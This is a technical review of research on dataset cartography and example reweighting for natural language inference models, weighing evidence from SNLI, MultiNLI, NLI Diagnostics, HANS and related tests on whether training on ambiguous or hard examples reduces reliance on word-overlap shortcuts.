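The best-known evidence for the proposal comes from the paper that made it. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of SNLI and on three different thirds of it: a random third, the third with the lowest confidence and the third with the highest variability. They did the same with MultiNLI, tuned the learning rate afresh each time and ran every condition with three seeds. The accuracies, in percent, were:

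| Training data | SNLI test set | NLI Diagnostics, after SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched | NLI Diagnostics, after MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 89.2 | 64.6 |
| Hard third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 65.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 66.9 |

NLI Diagnostics is the only test set here that people built independently of the training data. On it, the model trained on the ambiguous third of SNLI scored 1.7 points higher than the model trained on the full set, and the same comparison for MultiNLI gave a gain of 1.9 points. Training on the hard third gave gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points, a difference of two or three test pairs. On the mismatched half of MultiNLI, whose pairs come from new genres but were written by the same procedure, training on the ambiguous third scored 0.8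 points lower than training on the full set, so the gain did not carry over to ordinary pairs on unfamiliar subjects.

These results do not include HANS, and nothing in the table measures reliance on word overlap.

They are also the best of three seeds rather than averages, which favours whichever condition varies most. The best of three normally distributed runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Swayamdipta and colleagues give no standard deviations for NLI, but they do for a commonsense test, where they were 0.6 points for the ambiguous third and 0.1 for the full data. If the standard deviations on NLI Diagnostics were similar, reporting the best run would add about 0.4 points to the ambiguous third's lead.

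### Which kinds of inference improved

NLI Diagnostics sorts its pairs by the kind of reasoning they need. One of its four broad categories is predicate-argument structure, which concerns who did what to whom. It comes closest to HANS, with its passives and swapped subjects and objects. The next table shows how many points the ambiguous third gained in each category:

| Comparison | Word meaning | Predicate-argument structure | Logic | Knowledge |
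|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, against all the data | +3.9 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| SNLI, against a random third | +5.5 | +1.1 | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| MultiNLI, against all the data | +3.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| MultiNLI, against a random third | +4.2 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +2.9 |

Performance on word meaning improved most in all four comparisons. Compared with training on a random third of the data, which is the fairer baseline because it holds the amount of data constant, performance on predicate-argument structure improved least with both training sets. If selection worked mainly by reducing reliance on the overlap heuristic, one would expect nearly the opposite. The pattern would fit better with less reliance on giveaway words, as one would also expect from Gardner and colleagues' comparison of single words in the ambiguous part of SNLI.

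The breakdown is only suggestive, because each category covers just some of the pairs. *GLUE* (2018), which introduced the set, says the examples were picked by hand and meant for comparing models, not categories. Its builders offered the set for error analysis and did not expect scores on it to reflect how well a model generalises in practical use. It is therefore a rather odd way to test the claim that selection improves OOD accuracy in general.

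### How much a two-point gain is worth

NLI Diagnostics is small. Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, a page that hosts the data, lists 1,104 examples, and Swayamdipta and colleagues give 1,105. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error from the choice of test pairs is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,104) ≈ 0.0144, or 1.4 points

The standard error of the difference between two models tested on separate samples of this size would be √2 times that of a single model, or about 2.0 points. The 1.9-point gain after MultiNLI is slightly less than one standard error.

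This is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same pairs, and only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right add noise to the comparison. A gain of 1.9 points is a net 21 pairs. Suppose the model trained on ambiguous examples was right on 65 pairs that the other got wrong, and wrong on 44 that the other got right. The standard error of the net figure would be about √(65 + 44), or 10.4 pairs, and the gain would be about two standard errors. If the counts were 121 and 100, the net would still be 21, but the standard error would be 14.9 pairs and the gain only 1.4 standard errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues don't report these counts.

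However, NLI Diagnostics includes, where possible, several nearly identical sentence pairs with different labels made from one source sentence, and it counts 50 of its sentence pairs as 100 examples. A model that interprets one example in such a set correctly is more likely to get the others right, so the 1,104 examples carry less information than 1,104 unrelated ones would. If examples came in twos that a model always got right or wrong together, every standard error above would grow by a factor of 1.4.

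This leaves out the variation between training runs, which three seeds are too few to estimate well. Both gains are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but they come from the same test set, so any peculiarities of that set could affect both. Training on the ambiguous third of the data probably did no harm on NLI Diagnostics and may have helped a little, which is notable for so much less data.

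Comparing the hard third of MultiNLI with the ambiguous third gives a rough check on how noisy the scores are. Based on Du and colleagues' figures, the two sets share about nine-tenths of their examples, yet the scores from training on them differ by 1.6 points. Either the remaining tenth has a large effect on the scores, perhaps because it contains many of the mislabelled pairs, or differences of this size easily arise by chance.

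### Results outside NLI

Swayamdipta and colleagues found the same ordering on two other tasks, where they averaged the three runs. Models trained on the ambiguous third of WinoGrande scored 87.6% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar puzzles, compared with 87.2% for the hard third, 86.0% for all the data and 85.6% for a random third. The test has 424 questions, so the ambiguous third's lead over the full data is about seven questions. Among the rival methods in the same table, AFLite scored 86.6% and selection by forgetting events scored 84.8%, but most of the gaps between methods are also only a few questions.

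The result on QNLI is statistically stronger and more relevant to word overlap. In QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For the OOD test, Swayamdipta and colleagues used Adversarial SQuAD, whose makers had added misleading sentences to the source passages. One question is in which year the Denver Broncos secured a Super Bowl title for the third time. The misleading sentence is about the Dallas Buccaneers, who secured a "Champ Bowl title for the third time" in 1990. A model that matches words would wrongly decide that this sentence contains the answer.

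Training on the ambiguous third of the data gave 83.9% accuracy on this test, compared with 83.3% for the hard third, 81.7% for all the data and 78.3% for a random third. With 5,324 test examples, the 2.2-point lead of the ambiguous third over the full data is about three standard errors, even if the samples are treated as independent. This is the paper's best evidence that selecting examples can help against something like an overlap shortcut, but it is indirect because the paper gives only overall accuracy. A model that accepted fewer sentences of any kind would also reject more of the misleading ones, just as a model that predicts "entailment" less often does better on the non-entailed half of HANS.

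Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, found no such benefit on SQuAD, the question-answering task from which QNLI derives. The model must pick out the words in a passage that answer a question. Mandal scored the training examples with ELECTRA-small, trained the same kind of model on each third, and tested it on two versions of the adversarial data, AddSent and AddOneSent. Mandal reported F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one, and the percentage of exactly correct answers.

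Models trained on the ambiguous third of the data did worse than those trained on a random third on both adversarial sets, by 3.2 points of F1 on AddSent and 2.5 on AddOneSent. Training on the hard third gave a higher F1 than the random third on AddSent (56.6 against 55.1) but fewer exactly correct answers (45.7% against 48.0%). On AddOneSent, it scored lower than the random third on both measures. Training on the full set gave better results than any of the thirds on every test.

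Mandal reports the small F1 gain on AddOneSent, but the captions of the two adversarial results tables appear to be swapped. The scores for the full training data in the table captioned AddOneSent match the AddSent baseline that Mandal reports elsewhere, and those in the table captioned AddSent match the AddOneSent baseline. The conclusion is the same either way.

Mandal's null result is weak evidence because it rests on differences of two or three points between single runs of a small model. That model, ELECTRA-small, was also one of the two weak scoring models whose ambiguous examples lowered OOD accuracy in Du and colleagues' experiments, so the null result may be due to the scores rather than to question answering. Mandal suggests instead that SQuAD's artifacts are subtler than SNLI's and that its difficulty scores vary more widely. Either way, a gain with RoBERTa-large on one form of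 a task does not guarantee a gain with another model on another form of it.

### Why a model still needs easy examples

Training only on the most ambiguous examples can fail when the subset is too small. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous 50%, 33%, 25%, 17%, 10%, 5% and 1% of WinoGrande. Training went well down to 25%, but at 17% and below the model did no better than chance, even when they restarted training with other seeds. Random subsets of the same sizes failed only at 1%.

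Dataset size alone can't explain the failure. Large models often fail to train on small datasets, and 17% of WinoGrande is about 6,900 examples, but a random 17% is just as small.

Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples, fewer than 700, with easy ones was enough for the model to learn the task. It then scored higher on WinoGrande's own validation set than a model trained on a random 17% of the training data. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again.

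Adding easy examples made training work at this size, but it did not restore the OOD advantage that was the reason for selecting ambiguous examples. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the mixed subsets only matched the random 17% or did worse. Swayamdipta and colleagues left the right balance of easy and ambiguous examples as an open problem.

It is not settled why a few easy examples matter so much. One likely reason is that an example counts as "ambiguous" because the scoring model's predictions for it fluctuated while that model was also learning from easy examples. The easy examples taught the model the basics of the task, such as what the labels mean and which parts of the sentence to compare. A new model trained only on ambiguous examples lacks those basics. The update from each example may cancel the previous one, and the model can end up predicting one label for everything.

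This is a problem for reducing reliance on the overlap heuristic, because the easy examples that stabilize training probably also include most of the pairs that support the heuristic. Swayamdipta and colleagues did not examine which easy examples would be enough to stabilize training. Easy contradictions with no shared words might work as well as easy entailments with complete overlap, and they would do less to teach the model that shared words mean entailment.

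### Later tests on NLI data

Three later studies trained models on thirds of an NLI dataset and tested them on data from the same source, so they can show whether selection preserves in-distribution accuracy but not whether it improves out-of-distribution accuracy.

Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, report that the full training set gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy, but they use that term for accuracy on SNLI's own development and test sets. Those sets are in-distribution by the usual definition, so the study doesn't contradict the gain on NLI Diagnostics. They used DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, and report one figure for each subset.

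Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSCINLI*, built a dataset of 132,320 sentence pairs from research papers, with four labels: entailment, reasoning, contrasting and neutral. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base three times on each subset. Poesina, Caragea and Ionescu (2024), in *A Novel Cartography-Based Curriculum Learning Method Applied on RoNLI*, ran a similar experiment in Romanian, using a Romanian version of BERT and about 58,000 training pairs from Wikipedia. They ran each condition five times and tested the run with the best validation results. Both studies report macro F1, which averages the labels' F1 scores so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

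| Dataset and measure | All the data | Random third | Easy third | Ambiguous third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, accuracy | 89.8 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 88.9 | 58.6 |
| MSciNLI, macro F1 | 77.21 | not tested | 73.71 | 75.65 | 34.11 |
| RoNLI, macro F1 | 56 | not tested | 31 | 44 | 12 |

Training on the ambiguous third of the data worked better than training on either of the other thirds every time, and training on the full dataset worked better still. On MSciNLI, the full dataset's 1.6-point lead over the ambiguous third was statistically significant.

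Without a random third of MSciNLI for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the ambiguous pairs were more useful than other pairs. For a different purpose, Sadat and Caragea trained the same model on a random fifth of the data, balanced by label and research field, and it reached an F1 of 74.47. If F1 rises linearly with the logarithm of training set size between that fifth and the full set, a model trained on a random third would score about 75.3. The ambiguous third's 75.65 is barely higher, and the difference is smaller than the spread between runs on the random fifth (0.8 points).

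Training on only the hard examples gave surprisingly different results. RoBERTa-large lost almost no accuracy when Swayamdipta and colleagues trained it on the hard third of SNLI (91.8%), while DistilRoBERTa got only 58.6% from its own hard third of the same dataset. In RoNLI, the model trained on hard pairs answered "reasoning" for nearly every test pair, including almost all the neutral ones. It got 31% right, almost exactly what it would score by always giving that answer.

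Wrong labels probably explain part of this, since low confidence is a good indicator of them. The labels in the scientific and Romanian training sets came automatically from linking phrases. If the second sentence began with "Therefore", for instance, the pair was labelled "reasoning" and the phrase was deleted. When annotators checked a sample of MSciNLI pairs, 12% of the automatic labels differed from the label most annotators chose. If 12% of the training labels are also wrong and all of those pairs are in the hard third, they make up 36% of it.

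Having 36% of the training labels wrong would be bad, but most would still be right, and SNLI has a smaller share of wrong labels than that. Two further causes seem likely.

One is that the hard third can differ far more from the ambiguous third than it does for RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI. Poesina and colleagues' counts of each label in each group imply that the hard and ambiguous thirds of RoNLI share at most 76% of their pairs. With less overlap, the hard third contains more examples that stay at low confidence throughout training and fewer that the model eventually learns. The hard third in Swayamdipta and colleagues' experiments may have worked mainly because it was nearly the same set as the ambiguous third. Swayamdipta and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each subset and reported the best of three seeds, so a failed run would not have appeared in their table.

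The other cause is the balance of labels. RoNLI's hard third contains all 2,592 contrastive pairs and all 1,300 entailment pairs, and its easy third contains none, so the model trained on the easy third couldn't learn two of the four labels. Poesina and colleagues tried to correct such imbalances by repeating examples of the rarer labels, but the easy third had no examples of these two to repeat. The ambiguous third kept 967 contrastive and 375 entailment pairs. A model trained on it matched the overall accuracy of one trained on the full data (73%) but identified only 6% of the entailment pairs in the test set, compared with 54% for the model trained on the full data.

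Bishnu and Gondoputro also built subsets drawn half from one group and half from another. Easy plus ambiguous pairs gave 88.1%, slightly less than ambiguous pairs alone. Easy plus hard gave 60.0%, and ambiguous plus hard gave 40.2%, worse than either group alone. At about 180,000 pairs, a model evidently doesn't need easy examples to train on ambiguous ones, but a large share of very hard examples can make training fail.

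When mixed with enough other data, the hardest examples seem to have little effect either way. Sadat and Caragea got an F1 of 77.21 with the full MSciNLI training set, 77.47 after removing the hardest 5%, and 76.60 after removing the hardest 25%. Neither difference from the full set was significant. They conclude that all the training examples are useful, but the finding fits the opposite conclusion at least as well, because removing a quarter of the data made no detectable difference to in-distribution performance. They did not test whether it would have made a difference on pairs that contradict a shortcut.

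### The direct test on HANS

To address a question the other studies leave open, Bhargava and colleagues made separate data maps of MultiNLI with BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, trained each model on subsets chosen from its own map, and tested the trained models on HANS.

Training only on hard or ambiguous examples did not help the researchers' models. They relate this result to the failures on WinoGrande. They therefore first trained each model for two epochs on the easiest 25% of MultiNLI, then added hard examples in subsets of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 17%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 75% of the ranking. They repeated the procedure with ambiguous examples.

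RoBERTa-large did well on both MultiNLI and HANS with one hard subset, which contained about 25% of the training data, but it lost its performance on HANS after another 13% of the data was added. BERT-base did not do well on both with any hard subset, even though the subsets came from its own map. Neither model did well on both with ambiguous subsets. RoBERTa-large briefly improved on HANS with 5% of the data, but it lost that improvement before reaching 60% on MultiNLI.

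Bhargava and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of numbers, and do not claim that the favourable point beats ordinary training. Beating it would be hard, because RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of MultiNLI already got 80.0% on HANS with a standard training program and 82.1% with their own.

There is also a serious risk that the result is due to chance. Eight subset sizes, two kinds of example and two models make up to 32 combinations, of which one stood out. McCoy and colleagues found that HANS scores can differ a lot between runs that do equally well on MultiNLI, so one favourable result in 32 is weak evidence. A real effect of the hard examples might well fade as more typical data dilutes them, but the result would be more convincing if neighbouring subsets had shown part of the benefit.

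Bhargava and colleagues suggest that selection failed because MultiNLI contains so little evidence against its spurious patterns that the right subset is hard to find. This is plausible because counterexamples are scarce, but their training setup may also have contributed.

A model that starts with the easiest quarter probably sees many examples that fit the overlap heuristic before it sees many exceptions. The hard examples then have to correct its reliance on the heuristic, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues used them to train a fresh model from the start. Bhargava and colleagues also presented the examples in order of difficulty, while Swayamdipta and colleagues shuffled theirs. These differences might explain why training on ambiguous examples alone went so badly for Bhargava and colleagues and so well for Swayamdipta and colleagues, when both groups used RoBERTa-large and MultiNLI.

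The HANS result doesn't refute the gain on NLI Diagnostics, because the two groups trained their models differently and measured different things. It would help most to test two of Swayamdipta and colleagues' models on HANS, the one trained on the ambiguous third of MultiNLI and the one trained on a random third, with a decent number of seeds. The most direct evidence so far is one positive point for one model, and it involves hard examples, not the ambiguous ones that did best elsewhere.

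Bhargava and colleagues tested another way of selecting data without regard to difficulty. They grouped MultiNLI into 512 clusters of similar examples and trained BERT-base, with five seeds, on subsets drawn from as many clusters as possible. The model predicted "entailment" for most HANS pairs whether the subset was diverse or random. Using a larger model made far more difference than either selection method. With the standard program and all the training data, HANS accuracy rose from 54.0% for BERT-base to 72.0% for BERT-large.

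### How models answer when they are unsure

The misspelling experiment from the same study may help explain why hard examples don't fix the heuristic. Bhargava and colleagues misspelled words in the hard examples by inserting, substituting, swapping or deleting characters. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa had already been trained four times on the original version of each example.

Since the models had low confidence in these examples and the misspellings were random, one might expect predictions to flip in all directions. Instead, accuracy changed in opposite directions for entailed and contradictory pairs (in percentage points):

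| Misspelling | BERT: entailment | BERT: neutral | BERT: contradiction | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: neutral | RoBERTa: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert characters | +18.2 | +13.8 | −28.9 | +11.9 | +0.8 | −8.4 |
| Substitute characters | +35.5 | +1.6 | −23.9 | +20.4 | +5.9 | −17.6 |
| Swap characters | +23.8 | −1.6 | −15.5 | +18.1 | +3.3 | −13.9 |
| Delete characters | +31.7 | −11.2 | −10.3 | +18.4 | +5.8 | −16.3 |

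Some of these changes are larger than the ranges the paper gives in its text, which are 10 to 30 points for entailment and 10 to 20 for contradiction.

A lean towards entailment under uncertainty explains both changes in accuracy. Unequal label frequencies don't explain this lean, since entailment is no more common than the other labels in MultiNLI. If the models had memorised the labels of these hard pairs and the misspellings had disrupted the memory, accuracy should have dropped for all three labels. If the models had instead been mostly wrong on hard pairs, and any disturbance corrected some of the mistakes, accuracy on contradictions should have risen too.

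The lean towards entailment is odd because the misspellings reduced the word overlap. Bhargava and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that models learn the signs of non-entailment slowly and from few examples, so they may lose this knowledge first when the text is damaged. The second is that even a damaged pair keeps some matching words, and the model may rely on these when it can't detect subtler cues.

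The table gives accuracy for each label but not the new predictions, so it doesn't fully show how the answers changed. The gains on entailed pairs must come from extra "entailment" answers, but the lost contradictions could have become either "entailment" or "neutral". With BERT and deleted characters, accuracy also fell on neutral pairs, which suggests that some answers changed to "entailment". With inserted characters, however, accuracy on neutral pairs rose by almost 14 points.

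If the lean is real, it limits how much training on hard examples can help. Hard examples are, by definition, those where a model gives the right label little probability, and a model can fit many of them individually without changing its answer to a new pair that is just as confusing. HANS contains many such pairs for a model trained on MultiNLI. When the model can't work out who helped whom in "The senators were helped by the managers", it gives its default answer, which is wrong for half of HANS.

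## Training on everything, then giving hard examples more weight

Hard examples may help more if the model also learns from easy ones, which teach the basics of the task. A model trained only on hard or ambiguous pairs can miss those basics. One approach trains the model on the whole dataset first, then gives it extra training on the hard examples. Another uses every example throughout training but gives errors on the hard ones more weight.

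### A second pass over forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested the two-stage approach with BERT-base and MultiNLI:

1. Train a bag-of-words model on MultiNLI for five epochs and collect its 63,390 forgettable examples.
2. Fine-tune BERT-base on all of MultiNLI for three epochs, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) of 0.00005.
3. Fine-tune the same model for three more epochs on the forgettable examples alone, with a learning rate of 0.00001.

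The lower learning rate limits how much the second pass can undo what BERT learned in the first. A control run used 63,390 random pairs for the second pass, to check whether extra training on any examples would help.

| Examples in the second pass | Number | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 0 | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Random | 63,390 | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgettable for the bag-of-words model | 63,390 | 83.1% | 70.5% |
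| Forgettable for the BiLSTM | 46,740 | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgettable for BERT | 17,748 | 83.0% | 68.9% |

Extra training on random pairs had almost no effect, so the 7.6-point gain must come from the choice of examples. The gain is also large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.5 points before the second pass and 0.7 after it. Ordinary fine-tuning might still reach 70%, since scores from different implementations of it differ by as much as this gain.

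The first pass is essential. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT on the forgettable examples alone, it did much worse on MultiNLI than after training on equally many random pairs:

| Training set size | MultiNLI, forgettable only | MultiNLI, random | HANS, forgettable only | HANS, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,748 (BERT's) | 49.6% | 74.7% | 37.9% | 50.8% |
| 46,740 (BiLSTM's) | 66.7% | 78.8% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
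| 63,390 (bag-of-words model's) | 68.2% | 79.9% | 55.4% | 51.8% |

The 37.9% is the HANS score, although the paper's text gives it as the MultiNLI score. To score so far below 50%, BERT must have answered "entailment" about 24 percentage points more often on non-entailed pairs than on entailed ones. BERT's forgettable examples are the pairs on which its usual judgement fails, including mislabelled ones, so a model trained only on them may learn the reverse of some real regularities.

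The weak models' forgettable examples raised HANS accuracy slightly even without a first pass over the full training set, by 2.7 and 3.6 points over random pairs. But MultiNLI accuracy fell by about 12 points.

### What the second pass changes

A HANS score of 70.5% is the average of BERT's accuracy on the entailed and non-entailed halves of the test. If BERT still got every entailed pair right, it would get only 41% of the non-entailed pairs right. If its accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 90%, it would get 51% of the non-entailed pairs right. In these two cases, it would still answer "entailment" on 59% and 49% of the non-entailed pairs, respectively.

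Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues show the results for each heuristic and label only in a bar chart, which covers the version that used the BiLSTM's examples. They report a significant improvement on non-entailed pairs and a smaller drop on entailed pairs than rival methods had.

They also varied the threshold probability above which the model's answer counts as "entailment". Before the second pass, BERT could already tell entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs, but only with a very high threshold. After the second pass, the best threshold was 0.5. At least part of the gain therefore comes from the model assigning lower probabilities to entailment, which it can do without learning anything new about word order. Comparing BERT before and after the second pass, each at its own best threshold, would show how much of the gain remains.

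Results on ordinary MultiNLI pairs also suggest that two things changed at once. The next table splits the development set by whether a pair's word overlap is above or below average:

| MultiNLI development pairs | Before the second pass | After it (bag-of-words examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, high overlap | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| Entailed, low overlap | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Not entailed, high overlap | 85.5% | 86.9% |
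| Not entailed, low overlap | 84.6% | 85.0% |

Among entailed pairs, the accuracy advantage of high overlap shrank from 13.9 points to 11.7, as one would expect if BERT relied on overlap less. But accuracy also fell on entailed pairs with low overlap. If BERT had only stopped treating overlap as evidence of entailment, its accuracy on those pairs should have risen or stayed the same. The drop suggests that BERT also became less likely to answer "entailment" in general.

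The improvement from the second pass on the bag-of-words model's examples did not extend to AdversarialNLI, a collection of stress tests, or MNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The dataset cartography results are almost the reverse, since accuracy rose on a general OOD test but nobody measured reliance on the heuristic.

The shortcut that the second pass weakens seems to depend on the one the weak model uses. When the researchers selected examples with a BiLSTM that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on MNLI-hard rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. A bag-of-words model that sees both sentences makes many mistakes because of word overlap, so training on the examples it gets wrong mostly reduces reliance on overlap.

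The same procedure raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8% when the model was trained to recognise paraphrased questions. However, most pairs in that version of PAWS are not paraphrases, so a model could improve its accuracy just by answering "paraphrase" less often.

The second pass also helped larger models. The large version of XLNet, another pretrained language model, rose from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS, and its best run of three reached 86.8%. BERT-large reached 70.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as BERT-base after the second pass.

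### Why a weaker model finds better examples

BERT's own mistakes helped correct it, but less than the mistakes of a 560,000-parameter model that ignores word order did.

The weak model's set is also more than three times as large as BERT's, which could explain the difference. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore sampled it down to the size of BERT's set, and they report that the sample still worked significantly better.

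A more likely explanation is that BERT can memorise many of the counterexamples. A counterexample that BERT learns and never misclassifies again doesn't count as forgettable, even if BERT still uses the heuristic on new pairs. The bag-of-words model has less capacity to memorise exceptions, so it keeps misclassifying them and they stay in its forgettable set.

The pairs left in BERT's set are also more likely to have wrong labels. If 8,000 of MultiNLI's training pairs were mislabelled and all of them were forgettable for both models, they would make up 45% of BERT's 17,748 examples but only 13% of the bag-of-words model's 63,390. The real number is unknown, but any errors that appear in both sets make up a larger share of the smaller one.

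The advantage on HANS is small, at 1.6 points (70.5% against 68.9%). The time saved may matter more in practice, because one epoch takes the bag-of-words model about five minutes on four GPUs, compared with about half an hour for BERT-base.

### Combining a weak model with a strong one

In the two-pass method, an example is either in the second pass or not. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, instead adjust the influence of every example continuously with a *product of experts*, which multiplies the predictions of two models. They first train a weak model, TinyBERT, on all of MultiNLI and then freeze it. They add its raw score for each label to the main model's raw score for the same label:

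eⱼ = wⱼ + mⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weak model's score for label j, mⱼ is the main model's, and eⱼ is the combined score. Adding the raw scores has the same effect as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training updates only the main model to reduce the error of the combined prediction. Predictions at test time use only the main model's scores.

For each example, the pull on the main model's score for the correct label is 1 minus the combined probability of that label. In the invented cases below, the main model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, so ordinary training would always produce a pull of 0.3:

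| Weak model's prediction | Its probability for the correct label | Combined probability | Pull on the main model | Region of the weak model's data map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.03 | easy-to-learn |
| Unsure | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.30 | mostly ambiguous |
| Confident and wrong | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.76 | hard-to-learn |

The last column comes from a data map that Sanh and colleagues made by recording TinyBERT's training dynamics on MultiNLI. They located the 10,000 clearest examples of each group. The product of experts therefore gives extra influence to pairs that are hard for the weak model, ordinary influence to ambiguous pairs, and little to easy ones. Mislabelled pairs can gain influence in the same way.

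The researchers categorized 1,000 of the pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with the most confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. In another 43%, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation word. One pair in the first group was "Conservatives concede that some safety net may be necessary" and the same sentence about Democrats. A model can fit that pair by detecting the changed word, without learning anything about word order.

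Averaged over six runs, the results for BERT-base were:

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, overall | HANS pairs answered "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% | 86% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 62% |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% | 77% |

The product of experts more than doubled accuracy on non-entailed pairs, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 17 points, which cancelled over half of that gain. Adding some of the ordinary training loss gave nearly the same overall HANS score and reduced MultiNLI accuracy less. With this addition, the model answered "entailment" on 59% of the non-entailed pairs, compared with 44% for the product of experts alone.

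The remaining reliance depends on the heuristic. On the lexical-overlap pairs, the product-of-experts model got 72% of the entailed pairs and 75% of the non-entailed pairs right, so it no longer favored "entailment" there. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", it got only 36% right.

This method can also overcorrect if the weak model is too strong. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MultiNLI examples. The frozen weak model already labels most examples correctly, so the main model learns mostly from the examples the weak model gets wrong, and it can come to predict different labels from the weak model's.

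Effects on other OOD tests were mixed. When BERT-base was trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI, the product of experts raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 74.1% on SciTail, a set of entailment pairs made from science questions. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on NLI Diagnostics, where training on ambiguous examples had helped RoBERTa-large.

### Learning the weights during training

The weak model in a product of experts never changes, so it keeps giving influence to the same examples even after the main model has learned them. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, update the weights as the main model improves. They train two models against each other on the objective

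min over θ, max over φ, of Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ; φ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where f is the main model, ℓ is its loss on an example, and g is the weight that a second, much smaller network gives to that example. The main model adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the weighted loss, while the small network adjusts its parameters φ to increase it. The small network can do this only by giving more weight to the kinds of examples the main model gets wrong.

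BERT-base first trains normally for three epochs so that it has time to pick up the shortcuts. The small network that weights the examples ignores word order, as the bag-of-words model does. Korakakis and Vlachos rescale the example weights to average 1 and then add 1 to each, so no example loses all its influence. The weights they report range from 1.13 to 3.69, so the hardest examples count about three times as much as the easiest.

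They also tested two variations, one that lets the weights of easy examples fall to zero and one that gives the highest weights to the easiest examples:

| Training | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 62.6% |
| Minimax | 83.6% | 72.8% |
| Minimax, easy examples can drop to zero | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Minimax with the weights reversed | 84.3% | 59.6% |

Letting the easy examples drop out lowered accuracy on both test sets, which supports keeping them. Reversing the weights lowered HANS accuracy below that of ordinary training, so it matters which examples get the extra weight.

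Minimax training still leaves much of the heuristic in place. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 51.2% to 71.4% for lexical overlap and from 15.7% to 52.4% for subsequences, but only from 10.8% to 20.2% for constituents. On average, the model predicted "entailment" on 52% of non-entailed pairs, down from 74%. Accuracy on entailed pairs stayed between 92% and 98%, so minimax training introduced fewer new errors on those pairs than the product of experts did.

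These detailed figures may be slightly off, since they average 71.7%, a point below the reported total. The constituent and subsequence scores may also be swapped, because ordinary BERT did better on constituents than on subsequences in Sanh and colleagues' tests but worse here. Another table in the paper lists "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" as an entailed MultiNLI pair with a low weight. The pair looks like a HANS item and is not entailed, so the table probably contains an error.

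Korakakis and Vlachos warn that wrong labels can mislead the small network, since mislabelled pairs also have high losses. A larger network could make this worse by singling out individual pairs. The small network has to give similar weights to pairs with similar words, which probably offers some protection.

The gains on HANS were smaller for stronger models: 5.7 points for BERT-large, 4.2 for RoBERTa-large and 2.5 for XLNet-large. RoBERTa-large reached 79.1%, slightly below the 80.0% to 82.1% that Bhargava and colleagues got with ordinary fine-tuning.

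### Naming the shortcut in advance

Researchers who already know that overlap is the problem can target it directly. Utama and colleagues train a simple model on overlap features alone, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They also fine-tune an ordinary BERT model, the teacher, and use its probabilities as targets for a new model. When the simple model can already predict the correct label, they make the teacher's probabilities more even:

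new target for label j = pⱼ^(1 − β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1 − β)

where p is the teacher's probability and β is the simple model's probability for the correct label. If the teacher gives entailment, neutral and contradiction 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and β is 0.8, the new targets are about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.24. The new model still learns that entailment is the best answer, but not to be so sure of it when overlap alone would suggest it.

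Confidence regularization raised BERT-base from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS and left MultiNLI accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. A product of experts with the same overlap features reached 69.2% on HANS. Neither method scored higher on HANS than the second pass or minimax training, which used no knowledge of overlap. The main advantage of confidence regularization was that it avoided the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

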